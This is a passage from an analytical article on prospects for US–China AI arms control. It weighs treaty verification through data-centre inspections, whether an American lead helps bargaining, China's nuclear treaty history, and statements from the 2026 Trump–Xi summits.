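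AI resembles biology in that the same equipment has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories, so an AI treaty with inspections could do better than the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. But if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months' lead could be decisive, inspectors would have to work faster than they did with missiles. Inspectors who visited every three months could miss a 12-day training run, so some monitoring would have to be continuous.

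### Whether a lead helps or hinders bargaining

Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. Washington would then have more to offer, including chips, and Beijing would have more reason to want limits on American laboratories. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, made a related argument about chip controls in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, saying China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" before Miami. The controls give Beijing a reason to bargain over chips, but it could offer rare earths in return without accepting any limit on AI.

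Others expect Beijing to refuse any limit that would keep it in second place. China's nuclear history supports that expectation. In 1963 it denounced a treaty banning most nuclear tests as a fraud meant to protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. It signed a complete test ban in 1996, after finishing its own tests. It still declines to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

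Foreign Minister Wang Yi applied a similar principle to the whole relationship after the September summit. He said fairness means not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state media supplement in the Los Angeles Times.

Whether the two countries can agree depends largely on what kind of limit Washington proposes. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead. If both countries stopped all frontier training today, China would stay seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If they instead agreed on a common ceiling at today's American level, China could catch up in seven months. Beijing would much prefer the ceiling, but the United States would give up its lead. With an 18-month lead it would give up more, so a larger lead could make Washington less willing to offer terms Beijing would accept.

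Aschenbrenner suggests that the leading country could promise not to abuse its advantage. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a country can't make such a promise believable, and a larger US lead would leave Beijing less able to enforce one.

The American lead seems to have made Trump more willing to talk but less willing to accept limits. In September he cited it as a reason to refuse both sharing and slowing down. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said, according to CBS News. He agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel at the same summit. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

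Pressure didn't stop Beijing from talking to Washington in November either. Washington released its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Xi still met Trump at the airport and called for closer coordination on AI safety, though he had other reasons to be friendly, including a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

Trump sounded more open to rules afterwards. Frudd reported him saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

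The 2026 summits are therefore good evidence that an American lead is compatible with hotlines and talks, but they didn't test whether that lead would help secure binding limits. As far as the public record shows, Washington has not proposed a verified limit on training, so Beijing has not had to accept or refuse one. Xi gives up little by calling for human control as long as nobody is asking to inspect a Chinese data centre.
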